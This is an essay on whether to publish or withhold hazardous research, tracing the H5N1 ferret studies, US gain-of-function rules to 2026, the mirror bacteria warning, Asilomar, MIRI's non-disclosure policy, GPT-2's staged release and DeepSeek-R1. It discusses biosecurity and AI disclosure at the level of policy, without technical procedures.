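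The majority still wanted to withhold some information, so the board had not accepted a general rule that scientists should publish everything. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) explains that Fouchier had given the board further details that it did not want in the paper. The board was concerned about anything that would help someone build a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne.

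One of the dissenters, CIDRAP director Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication. The letter leaked in April, and NIH director Francis Collins accepted the board's advice the same month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

### Did publication help public health?

Supporters of publication expected health officials to look for the published mutations in samples from birds and people. If a dangerous combination started to appear, officials could cull infected flocks, choose better strains for vaccines or increase stockpiles. Open publication might also bring in new researchers. In *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011), the virologist Vincent Racaniello argued that unknown scientists with a fresh view often do the best experiments,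 and that a list of approved readers would exclude them.

The board's minority doubted that knowing the mutations would be of much use soon. Wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so officials who concentrated on the published mutations could miss more important ones. They also warned that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

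Laboratories have since used the findings to help assess new strains. Supporters of the research often mention Cambodia, where in 2013 scientists found that viruses from patients had mutations related to those in the ferret studies. They say this discovery contributed to a decision to prepare a candidate vaccine. But human cases in Cambodia had risen sharply that year, which was already a good reason to prepare one, so it is hard to say how much the published mutations influenced the decision.

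The spread of H5N1 among American dairy cattle supports the minority's doubts about surveillance. Scientists confirmed the outbreak in March 2024, but genetic studies indicate that the virus had probably entered cattle months earlier. Knowing which mutations to look for was little help during that time because nobody was testing cows. But once laboratories had samples, they could check them for mutations known from earlier experiments, including the ferret studies, and judge the risk to people more quickly.

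Publication has modestly improved risk assessment, but nobody has shown that it prevented an outbreak or saved a known number of lives. A redacted paper and a working system for sharing the mutations with public health laboratories could have provided some of that benefit. Nobody is known to have used the papers to make a weapon. That is reassuring, but a decade or so without an attack is weak evidence about the risk of a rare event, and the papers remain available as laboratory techniques improve.

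### Accidents and the limits of redaction

Removing details from a paper could make deliberate misuse harder, but it would not stop a virus from escaping the laboratory that made it. Publication could increase that risk by encouraging more laboratories to repeat the work. In 1977 a flu strain nearly identical to one from around 1950 reappeared and spread around the world, and many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

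Estimates of the risk differ enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing this kind of work had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Ten laboratories doing such work for ten years would together have roughly a 1 to 10 per cent chance of starting one. Fouchier calculated that his laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in billions of years.

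Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk from past accident rates in other high-security laboratories, some of which may have been less careful than Fouchier's, while Fouchier estimated it from the combined effect of his laboratory's precautions. His result is very hard to believe, because the chance that he overlooked a way for several precautions to fail together is far greater than one in billions. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate may still be too high for a well-run flu laboratory. But even a much smaller risk would matter if the practical benefit was as modest as the evidence since 2012 suggests.

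### Two groups with the same funder

Two groups obtained similar results at about the same time, but NIH had funded both to study how bird flu could adapt to mammals. Their similar results are therefore weak evidence that someone would soon have done the work anyway. If NIH had refused both grants, perhaps neither group would have obtained its result in 2011.

The board thought that other laboratories were likely to consider similar experiments, and it noted that both groups had used well-known techniques. This supports the first premise of the rediscovery argument, that others could do the work, but it does not show how soon they would have found the money, a suitable laboratory and a reason to try. In May 2013 a Chinese team in Harbin reported bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between guinea pigs. Scientists outside the two original groups therefore had the skill and the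 interest, but the team published a year after Kawaoka's paper, so its work is not clear evidence of independent rediscovery.

Because two groups had completed the experiments, withholding one paper would have achieved little if the other had appeared in full, so any restriction had to cover both. A single funder could have stopped both projects before the experiments, but afterwards the decision involved two journals, two universities and two governments.

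### Deciding before the experiment

Lewis and colleagues, who use the H5N1 dispute as one of their main examples, argue that existing biological security rules are poorly suited to dangerous information. Most of these rules control access to pathogens and laboratories, but a reader can copy a paper without access to either. They recommend that scientists and funders try to anticipate hazardous findings before the work begins, consider how much they would help well-meaning and malicious people, and disclose them in the way that gives malicious people the least advantage.

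The first recommendation suits the ferret experiments well. Both groups set out to learn whether H5N1 could spread between mammals, so a reviewer could have seen from the proposals that a positive result might be dangerous. The recommendation would have helped less in the mousepox case, where the researchers did not expect a dangerous result. Scientists still need a plan for what to do after a surprise of that kind.

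The other two recommendations allow more options than publishing or withholding a paper. For example, a researcher could give public health laboratories a list of worrying mutations and publish it after they had updated their tests. A reviewer would still have to judge who could use the information, and the board's members could not agree about that even when they had the manuscripts.

### US rules from 2012 to 2024

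The board had already concluded that reviewers should identify dangerous projects early, before a paper was ready for publication. The day before it announced its reversal, the US government issued a policy requiring agencies to review certain experiments with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. Such experiments are often called "gain-of-function" research because they give a pathogen a new ability or strengthen an existing one. The term also covers much harmless work, so officials have found it hard to write rules that apply only to dangerous experiments.

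Laboratory mistakes in 2014 increased the pressure for stricter rules. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and one of its laboratories sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with existing funding to stop voluntarily, and NIH later exempted some projects.

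The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review for proposals that might create or use enhanced versions of viruses likely to cause a pandemic. Reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The rules did not count ordinary surveillance and vaccine development as enhancement. In 2019 journalists reported that the department had approved flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that the department had not published its reasons, so other scientists could not check its judgement.

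The COVID-19 pandemic and concern about American-funded research on bat viruses in Wuhan led to another policy revision in May 2024. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that the new policy replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories and also covered threats to crops and livestock. It was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Agencies had a year to prepare.

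### The ban of 2026

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that scientists who wanted tighter rules welcomed the order but worried about its vague wording. The order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement, but they took more than 14 months.

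The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. The ban covers research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or infect new kinds of host. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh the potential harm against any contribution to medical countermeasures.

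Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for a group that campaigns against risky virus research, thinks the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). That seems right, since both groups set out to make a bird virus spread between mammals. But the ban applies only to federal money, so a foreign laboratory with its own funding could continue. The policy requires American institutions that receive federal money to report privately funded research of this kind, but does not forbid the research.

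A new independent review body must approve borderline projects and make sure that they do not fall into the banned category. The distinction will be difficult to apply because officials define "potential" outcomes as those that experts would expect with a non-trivial likelihood, but give no threshold for a "substantial risk". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch thought agencies could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead.

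The policy requires much less of journals than of funders. It suggests that editors consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work, but does not require them to remove anything. It also counts information hazards, the dangers of publishing a result, among the harms that can make research too dangerous to fund. Officials can therefore refuse a grant on those grounds, whereas in 2011 they paid for the ferret experiments and then tried to hide the details.

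Officials announced the policy before they had finished putting it into practice. NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it issued its own requirements. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which would have ended in mid-November, and another gives them 180 days, which would run into January 2027. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still described the flagged projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for the guidance.

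## Mirror bacteria: warning in public to prevent the work

In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists publicly asked that nobody ever build mirror bacteria, organisms that do not exist and that nobody yet knows how to make. Some of the group had hoped to make them. They spoke up at least a decade before anyone could expect to succeed, whereas the bird flu dispute began only after two laboratories had finished their experiments. They also used publicity to try to stop the work, unlike Szilard, who had relied on secrecy.

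### Mirror-image molecules and mirror-image life

Many molecules in living things are "handed", or chiral. A handed molecule and its mirror image have the same parts joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Because molecules in a cell work by fitting together, a reversed one usually doesn't fit the others. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Kate Adamala, a University of Minnesota biologist who tries to build cells from non-living parts, compares this to her left glove not fitting her right hand.

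Chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins and stretches of DNA. These molecules are hard for the body to break down and tend not to trigger an immune response, so they could become long-lasting drugs. The molecules cannot reproduce, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes them as not a focus of concern.

A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules and would be able to reproduce. The properties that make a mirror drug useful could make the bacterium dangerous. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that kill ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. Much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness, but it might be able to feed on nutrients that have no handedness. In the worst case that the 38 scientists considered, mirror bacteria would spread like an invasive species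 and cause deadly infections in many kinds of plants and animals, including people.

Evolution cannot produce mirror bacteria, because it would have to reverse all of a cell's handed molecules at once. The danger arises only if people build them, so nobody can present that work as preparation for a natural threat, as the bird flu researchers could with theirs.

### What the scientists asked for

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science*. The 38 signatories worked in nine countries, including China, India and Brazil. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. The accompanying technical report had 24 authors and was 299 pages long, according to Myers in *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria*.

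The signatories recommended that nobody be permitted to do research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria, even ones with built-in safeguards, and that funders say openly that they will not pay for it. They also wanted to prevent the production of a complete mirror genome and a full set of mirror proteins, components that would bring someone close to a living cell. They suggested that governments consider monitoring purchases of certain mirror-image chemicals and passing laws against creating mirror life.

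They wanted most of the surrounding science to continue. They proposed no new restrictions on making mirror proteins and DNA for medicine or basic research. They also wanted biologists to keep trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts, as long as the work did not directly enable a mirror bacterium. In case prevention failed, they suggested research on how to detect mirror bacteria and how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. Scientists would do this research openly and with international partners, without making the bacteria or their key components.

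Of the five things people can restrain, the signatories concentrated on construction, along with the research aimed directly at it. They encouraged discussion. They also found the sort of dividing line that Drexler thought nanotechnology lacked, because a mirror bacterium could copy itself, unlike a mirror molecule.

The article put the capability at least a decade away, and the two signatories in Think Global Health estimated 10 to 30 years. James Smith, another signatory, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people estimate the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. These are rough guesses about a project nobody has planned in detail. But if the cost estimate is even roughly right, no ordinary laboratory could afford the work, and a small number of large funders could stop most of it by refusing to fund it.

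### How supporters became opponents

Mirror-image life was an old idea. Louis Pasteur discovered handedness in molecules in 1848 and had speculated about mirror-image life by 1860. In 2010, *Wired* ran an article on mirror cells whose headline suggested they might kill everyone. According to WHO, scientists had talked informally about the risks for decades, but nobody had assessed them thoroughly.

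Meanwhile some biologists had begun early work towards a mirror cell, out of curiosity and because it might make mirror drugs. Adamala was one of them, but she gave up the goal after studying the risks. The article says most of its authors at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major danger. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their analysis changed their minds.

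The warning is somewhat more credible because these scientists were arguing against work they had wanted to do, but that doesn't prove they were right. People who stayed sceptical of the warning had no reason to sign it, so the list of signatories doesn't show how many experts examined the question and were unconvinced.

Before publishing, the group added immunologists, plant scientists, ecologists and biosecurity specialists as authors, because synthetic biologists know how to assemble cells but the danger depends on immune systems and ecology. The *Science* article does not say which officials or other outsiders the group consulted beforehand, or how it weighed the risk of publicising the idea. The article describes in general terms how someone might eventually build a mirror bacterium but gives no procedure, and nobody has a complete one.

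### Why silence would not have worked

Silence works best when few people know an idea and nobody else is working towards it. Many people already knew about the idea of mirror bacteria, and some were openly working towards them without understanding the danger. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate among scientists and diplomats in Geneva, notes that American, Chinese and European public funders had supported early mirror biology. If Adamala and her colleagues had quietly returned to other work, those funders could have paid someone else. McMillan and Abelson had published the first step towards plutonium in 1940 because nobody had told them why it mattered, and biologists trying to make a mirror cell were in much the same position.

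*Biological risk from the mirror world*, a commentary on the article, concludes that people can avoid the threat only if they all know about it. Each funder and laboratory has to recognise the danger and expect others to recognise it too. Private warnings can alert them to the danger, but a public statement is much better at leading them to expect that others will recognise it too.

It also mattered that the warning came early. In 2024 no company sold anything made by mirror bacteria, no government had a lead to protect, and no researcher had a finished paper waiting for publication, so the people asked to stop were giving up only an ambition. If the warning had come a few years before success, some of them would have had laboratories and investors depending on the work, and would have found the case against it harder to accept.

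The rediscovery argument is also weak against a halt of this kind. Others can reach the idea, but building the organism is the expensive part, and the scientists who issued the warning estimate that nobody could do it soon. The fear that a rival will gain by continuing also has less force than usual, because an organism that infected crops and people everywhere would harm the country that made it. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a report by the research organisation RAND, lists the people this reasoning would not deter. They might reject the scientific warnings, believe they could control the organism, or think it would make a controllable weapon.

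### The recombinant DNA pause and Asilomar

Biologists had publicly halted some of their own work once before. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues in California showed how to splice DNA from one organism into a bacterium, which would then copy the spliced, or recombinant, DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium, after colleagues pointed out that the virus could cause tumours in animals and that the bacterium might spread.

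In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not naturally carry. The second was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution in experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the halt.

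The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. For biological containment, researchers would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In June 1976 NIH turned the scheme into rules for the scientists it funded, with four levels of physical containment.

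NIH began to relax the rules within a few years, partly because experiments had reduced the fear. In one series, scientists in a maximum-security laboratory put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus.

Critics complain that the organisers limited Asilomar to laboratory safety. The organisers left out biological weapons and altering human genes, and they said little about commercial use, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the gene-splicing method in November 1974. Soviet biologists attended the conference while their government was starting a secret programme to use the new genetics in weapons. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and stopped the riskier experiments there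 for several months.

Adamala and her colleagues avoided some of these omissions by discussing deliberate misuse and inviting governments, industry and the public to join the debate. They also rejected the use of weakened bacteria, the solution that ended the 1974 halt. They argued that a weakened mirror bacterium might escape its safeguards through evolution or human error, and that once one existed, someone could fairly easily engineer the safeguards out. They therefore wanted a halt that would continue unless strong evidence showed mirror life to be safe, whereas Berg's group had needed only a pause while scientists worked out how to proceed safely.

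### Is the danger overstated?

Many biologists feared recombinant DNA in 1974, but it turned out to be much safer than they expected, so a sceptic could expect the same of mirror bacteria. The evidence does not rule this out. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), the notes of an expert meeting chaired by the British government's chief scientific adviser, points out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it less able to cause disease. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. The experts thought some existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. In a letter to *Science*, other researchers suggested that immune systems might recognise mirror versions of the sugar chains found on cells.

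The signatories do not claim to know the odds. One of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, says in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there is too little information for a definite estimate. Their argument depends on what would happen if the pessimists were right. Doctors could give patients antibiotics, but nobody could treat every forest and field. The technical report, in a passage quoted by Micah Hanks, considers releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria and concludes that this could reduce their numbers but would probably not avert large and irreversible harm.

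Recombinant DNA is a poor guide here because scientists learned that it was safe by making it in sealed laboratories, and making mirror bacteria would create the danger. Researchers can test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, as the signatories recommend, and the results might greatly change the estimate of the risk. But the British experts thought that nobody would understand many of the risks unless mirror life existed. If so, the evidence that could end the halt may never be available, and people should judge the proposal as a permanent ban. A ban is easier to accept for mirror bacteria, which would have few benefits, than it would have been for recombinant DNA, which soon gave doctors human insulin.

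### Drawing attention to the idea

The warning is also an attention hazard. For now, the resources needed limit who could act on it, since making a mirror bacterium might take half a billion dollars and years of work by scarce specialists.

That protection will get weaker. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so increase the number of people who might try. A builder would need both of the fields that the signatories want to protect, mirror molecules and synthetic cells. BBC Science Focus reports that the combination worries some experts. Laboratories could follow every recommendation and still leave less work for someone who ignores them, while the warning remains publicly available.

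The authors were probably still right to publish. The idea had appeared in a popular magazine 14 years earlier, so staying silent would have hidden only their assessment of it. The people most likely to build a mirror cell in the meantime were well-meaning scientists who needed to hear that assessment. But the publicity makes the controls on key components more important.

### Where to draw the line on useful research

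The British experts warned that if governments banned everything called mirror life, beneficial work on drugs and materials could also stop. A narrower rule limiting the length of mirror DNA would make a mirror genome harder to produce, but it would also hinder people who want to use this durable material to store data.

The signatories had tried to meet this objection by distinguishing mirror molecules from mirror organisms, and NTI's *Risky Business* defends the distinction by arguing that mirror organisms have no practical benefit. That claim is slightly too strong. The British experts noted that a mirror bacterium could in principle produce some promising mirror molecules that chemists could not yet make in quantity. WHO replies that improved chemical methods could meet the need. This is a forecast, but having to wait for better chemistry seems a minor drawback.

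The harder disagreement is about the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make proteins in cells, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins in a test tube. GESDA calls it a crucial missing milestone on the way to a mirror organism. WHO reports that some scientists think nobody should build one, although the *Science* article did not name it among the components to prevent. Ting Zhu, a Chinese chemist whose laboratory has made several mirror enzymes, did not sign the warning. He has proposed guidelines for all synthetic organisms, mirror or not.

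### From a warning to rules, 2025–2026

By January 2026, several researchers who had been working towards mirror life had publicly given it up, and nobody was known to be trying to create it. Nobody could have succeeded by then, so it is not yet clear whether researchers would still hold back if they were close to succeeding.

The signatories continued the discussion through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Smith directs. In February 2025, at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, 96 biotechnology experts signed a statement agreeing with the warning's conclusions. Most participants in a conference in Paris that year also agreed that nobody should create mirror life. The US National Academies held a workshop in September, and their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists the technical questions it left open, including how to detect mirror molecules or cells. Another conference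 took place in Singapore in September 2026, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

Funders acted faster than governments. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders refused to support attempts to create mirror life or told grant holders to avoid enabling it. The Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy are among those that have ruled out funding such attempts. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

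Official assessments have mostly supported the warning, but not all of them are independent of it. The WHO's assessment relies heavily on the *Science* article, and two of the 12 experts at the British meeting had signed that article. As a group, though, the experts at the meeting were more cautious and thought mirror organisms were at least decades away. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. In 2026, the UN board called for a global forum to agree on red lines well before mirror life becomes possible.

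In the Geneva debate, participants asked who was funding the alarm as well as the science, since much of the campaign's money came from philanthropists concerned with human extinction. The donors' motives do not make the biology wrong, but it would help if more of its reviewers had played no part in the original warning. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is preparing recommendations for governments. Two of its four co-chairs signed the warning, and the group receives administrative support from the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund.

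The United States took the firmest national step in July 2026, when it banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban also covers the creation of mirror organisms, a provision that Wain-Hobson found in a footnote. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) explains that violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. That is a serious threat to a university, but not to a privately funded company. In September 2026, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reported that no government had yet passed a law against the research and that scientists disagreed about whether a ban was premature.

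RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) sets out a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. RAND's researchers doubt that governments can wait and adapt, because there may be few warning signs before the first organism exists. They consider secrecy impractical and destabilising, since a country that hid its research would make others suspect a weapon. They want the United States to begin with China, through shared risk assessments and open scientific work. Policy organisations from the two countries had already issued a joint statement in February 2026 saying that nobody should ever create such organisms. The statement binds neither government, and inspectors would still need a way to tell a laboratory making mirror drugs from one assembling a mirror cell.

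## Artificial intelligence: holding back research results and models

Several AI organisations have kept building AI systems while withholding some of their ideas, methods or finished models. This is nearly the reverse of what the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria wanted, which was to publicise the danger and stop anyone from building the organism. The AI organisations' rivals work on similar problems and often publish, which makes it possible to estimate how long some of these secrets lasted.

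### MIRI's undisclosed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit, was founded in 2000 and has worked since about 2003 on how to make smarter-than-human AI systems safe. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit.

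MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would let people reason clearly about powerful AI, but Soares could not tell in advance whether those concepts would also help people build it. He thought they might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors by calculating an upper and a lower bound for each number. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing a discovery of that kind would be safe. They might instead resemble probability theory, which doesn't recognise images by itself but which researchers relied on to develop programs that identify cats in photographs. In that case, publishing MIRI's results might speed up dangerous AI years later. Soares therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

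He also thought secrecy would help his staff think. Some had found themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. The only evidence is their own impression. But if they were right, MIRI would benefit from secrecy even if someone else found the same results the next day, so the rediscovery argument does not count against this reason for it.

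Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited, the more likely others were to find its results independently. He considered this a drawback, because the others would have wasted time repeating the work, but he did not think it meant MIRI should publish everything immediately.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was the theory, the difficulty of the subject or MIRI's execution. Secrecy may have contributed by preventing outsiders from pointing out mistakes, but outsiders could not judge whether it had. The feared shortage of money did not occur. MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy by December 2020 and did not hold a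 formal fundraiser. It still kept most of its work private, with some exceptions in mathematics.

MIRI's experience is weak evidence about how quickly others rediscover a secret. The failed project was an attempt to replace the usual way of training AI, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Companies made rapid progress with the usual method, so they had little reason to look for MIRI's alternative. The institute later put policy and public communication ahead of research, as its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains, and began to campaign for an international halt.

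### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and can therefore write text. GPT-2 could produce several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments.

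To run a model, people need its weights, the numbers set during training. OpenAI released the weights of four versions, from smallest to largest, over almost nine months.

| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Researchers began trying to reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Two other teams held back their own large models |
| August | 774 million | Nvidia trained a version with 8.3 billion; two students released one with 1.5 billion |
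| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | |

OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes staged release as a way to leave time between versions to study risks and benefits. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI also hoped to give people time to prepare for misuse and society time to adapt. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers suspected that the staged release was a publicity stunt and complained that they could not check the work, while people in AI policy mostly approved.

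By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and nobody had publicly released a model of the full size. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. For about six months, people who could have released a full-size model chose not to, without any formal agreement.

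Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience with language models, ended it in late August. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted another team's published code for a similar model, Grover, and collected their own training text by following links that Reddit users had recommended. The computing would have cost about $50,000, but Google provided it. They argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

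The students worked from OpenAI's paper, so they had not rediscovered GPT-2 independently. OpenAI had published the idea and most of the method but withheld the full-size trained model, which others could reproduce for the price of a car. Withholding it kept full-size weights from the public for about six months. OpenAI then held back its own weights for another two and a half months, which achieved much less.

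When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible, by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat.

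OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which was not accurate enough to rely on. If a website received 10,000 comments, 100 of them machine-written, a detector that judged 95 per cent of each kind correctly would flag 95 machine-written comments and 495 written by people. In August OpenAI had estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

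The delay in releasing GPT-2 gave researchers time to measure the problem but did not produce a good defence. The lack of misuse may mean that the delay was unnecessary, or that GPT-2's writing was too unreliable to be useful to criminals. OpenAI expected more misuse once such models became more coherent, so it had practised holding back a model for which a mistake would do little harm.

### Do the rules for software flaws fit AI?

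People on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute drew arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before going public. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether disclosure rules that work for software flaws also work for AI research.

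In their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would obtain the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves, learning it from other attackers, or reading it when a different research group publishes it. They count the first two possibilities in the decision but not the third, for the reason they gave about rules for a whole field. A single rediscovery can do as much harm as many separate ones if one capable group finds a technique and sells it to others.

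They then consider whether attackers can use published research. This depends on whether attackers follow research at all, how much money and skill they need in addition to the paper, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. For example, someone with a copy of a detector can test messages against it until one gets through.

Publishing research helps defenders only if they learn something new from it, someone then looks for a solution, a solution exists, and the people at risk can adopt it at a reasonable cost. Warnings about obscure weaknesses are valuable, but defenders have probably already thought of any obvious misuse.

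The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 shows why publication often works for software. It was a mistake in OpenSSL, a program many websites use to encrypt their traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was long, and ask the server to repeat it. The server would fill the gap with whatever was in its memory, sometimes including passwords. Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw separately that spring, after it had apparently gone unnoticed for two years. OpenSSL's developers announced it on 7 April together with a corrected version.

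Shevlane and Dafoe use voice imitation as their example of an AI capability. In 2019, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive over the phone and obtain money. The table applies their questions to both cases.

| Question | Heartbleed | Imitating a voice |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Quite possibly, since two teams found the flaw at about the same time | A few might, but most fraudsters could not invent the method |
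| Can they use it? | Yes, with a short program | Yes, once someone turns the research into a simple tool |
| Do defenders learn something new? | Yes, because the flaw was obscure | Not much, because the fraud is easy to imagine |
| Is there a fix? | Yes, a small change to the code | Only partial ones, such as calling back on a known number |
| Can the fix spread? | Quickly to well-run websites, slowly to neglected equipment | Slowly, because many people must change their habits |

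Publishing the flaw still did some harm. Within about a day, someone used Heartbleed to steal some 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. But website owners could remove the flaw, whereas a company cannot make its staff stop recognising one another by voice.

Automatic detection is a weaker defence than it may appear. When Grover's developers removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many new examples. Detecting fake voices could also mean monitoring private phone calls and sometimes flagging genuine ones.

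Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would enable more misuse than it prevented. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of publishing, so their conclusion is not a general case for secrecy. It also depends on their expectation that AI would mostly exploit human habits, which are hard to change. The older rules fit much better when an AI system finds flaws in software, because engineers can repair them.

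### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The model works through a problem in many written steps before it answers, which made it much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and that results improved with more training and more time spent on each answer. It did not publish the training method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to keep a competitive advantage.

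The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated a similar model on 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, after another 61 days, it released R1 with its weights and an explanation of how it had trained the model. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, R1 beat the finished version of o1 on 5 of 11 benchmark tests run by DeepSeek itself.

In the central experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek gave an ordinary language model problems whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics questions with a single result and programming tasks graded by a set of tests. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, but did not tell it how to reason.

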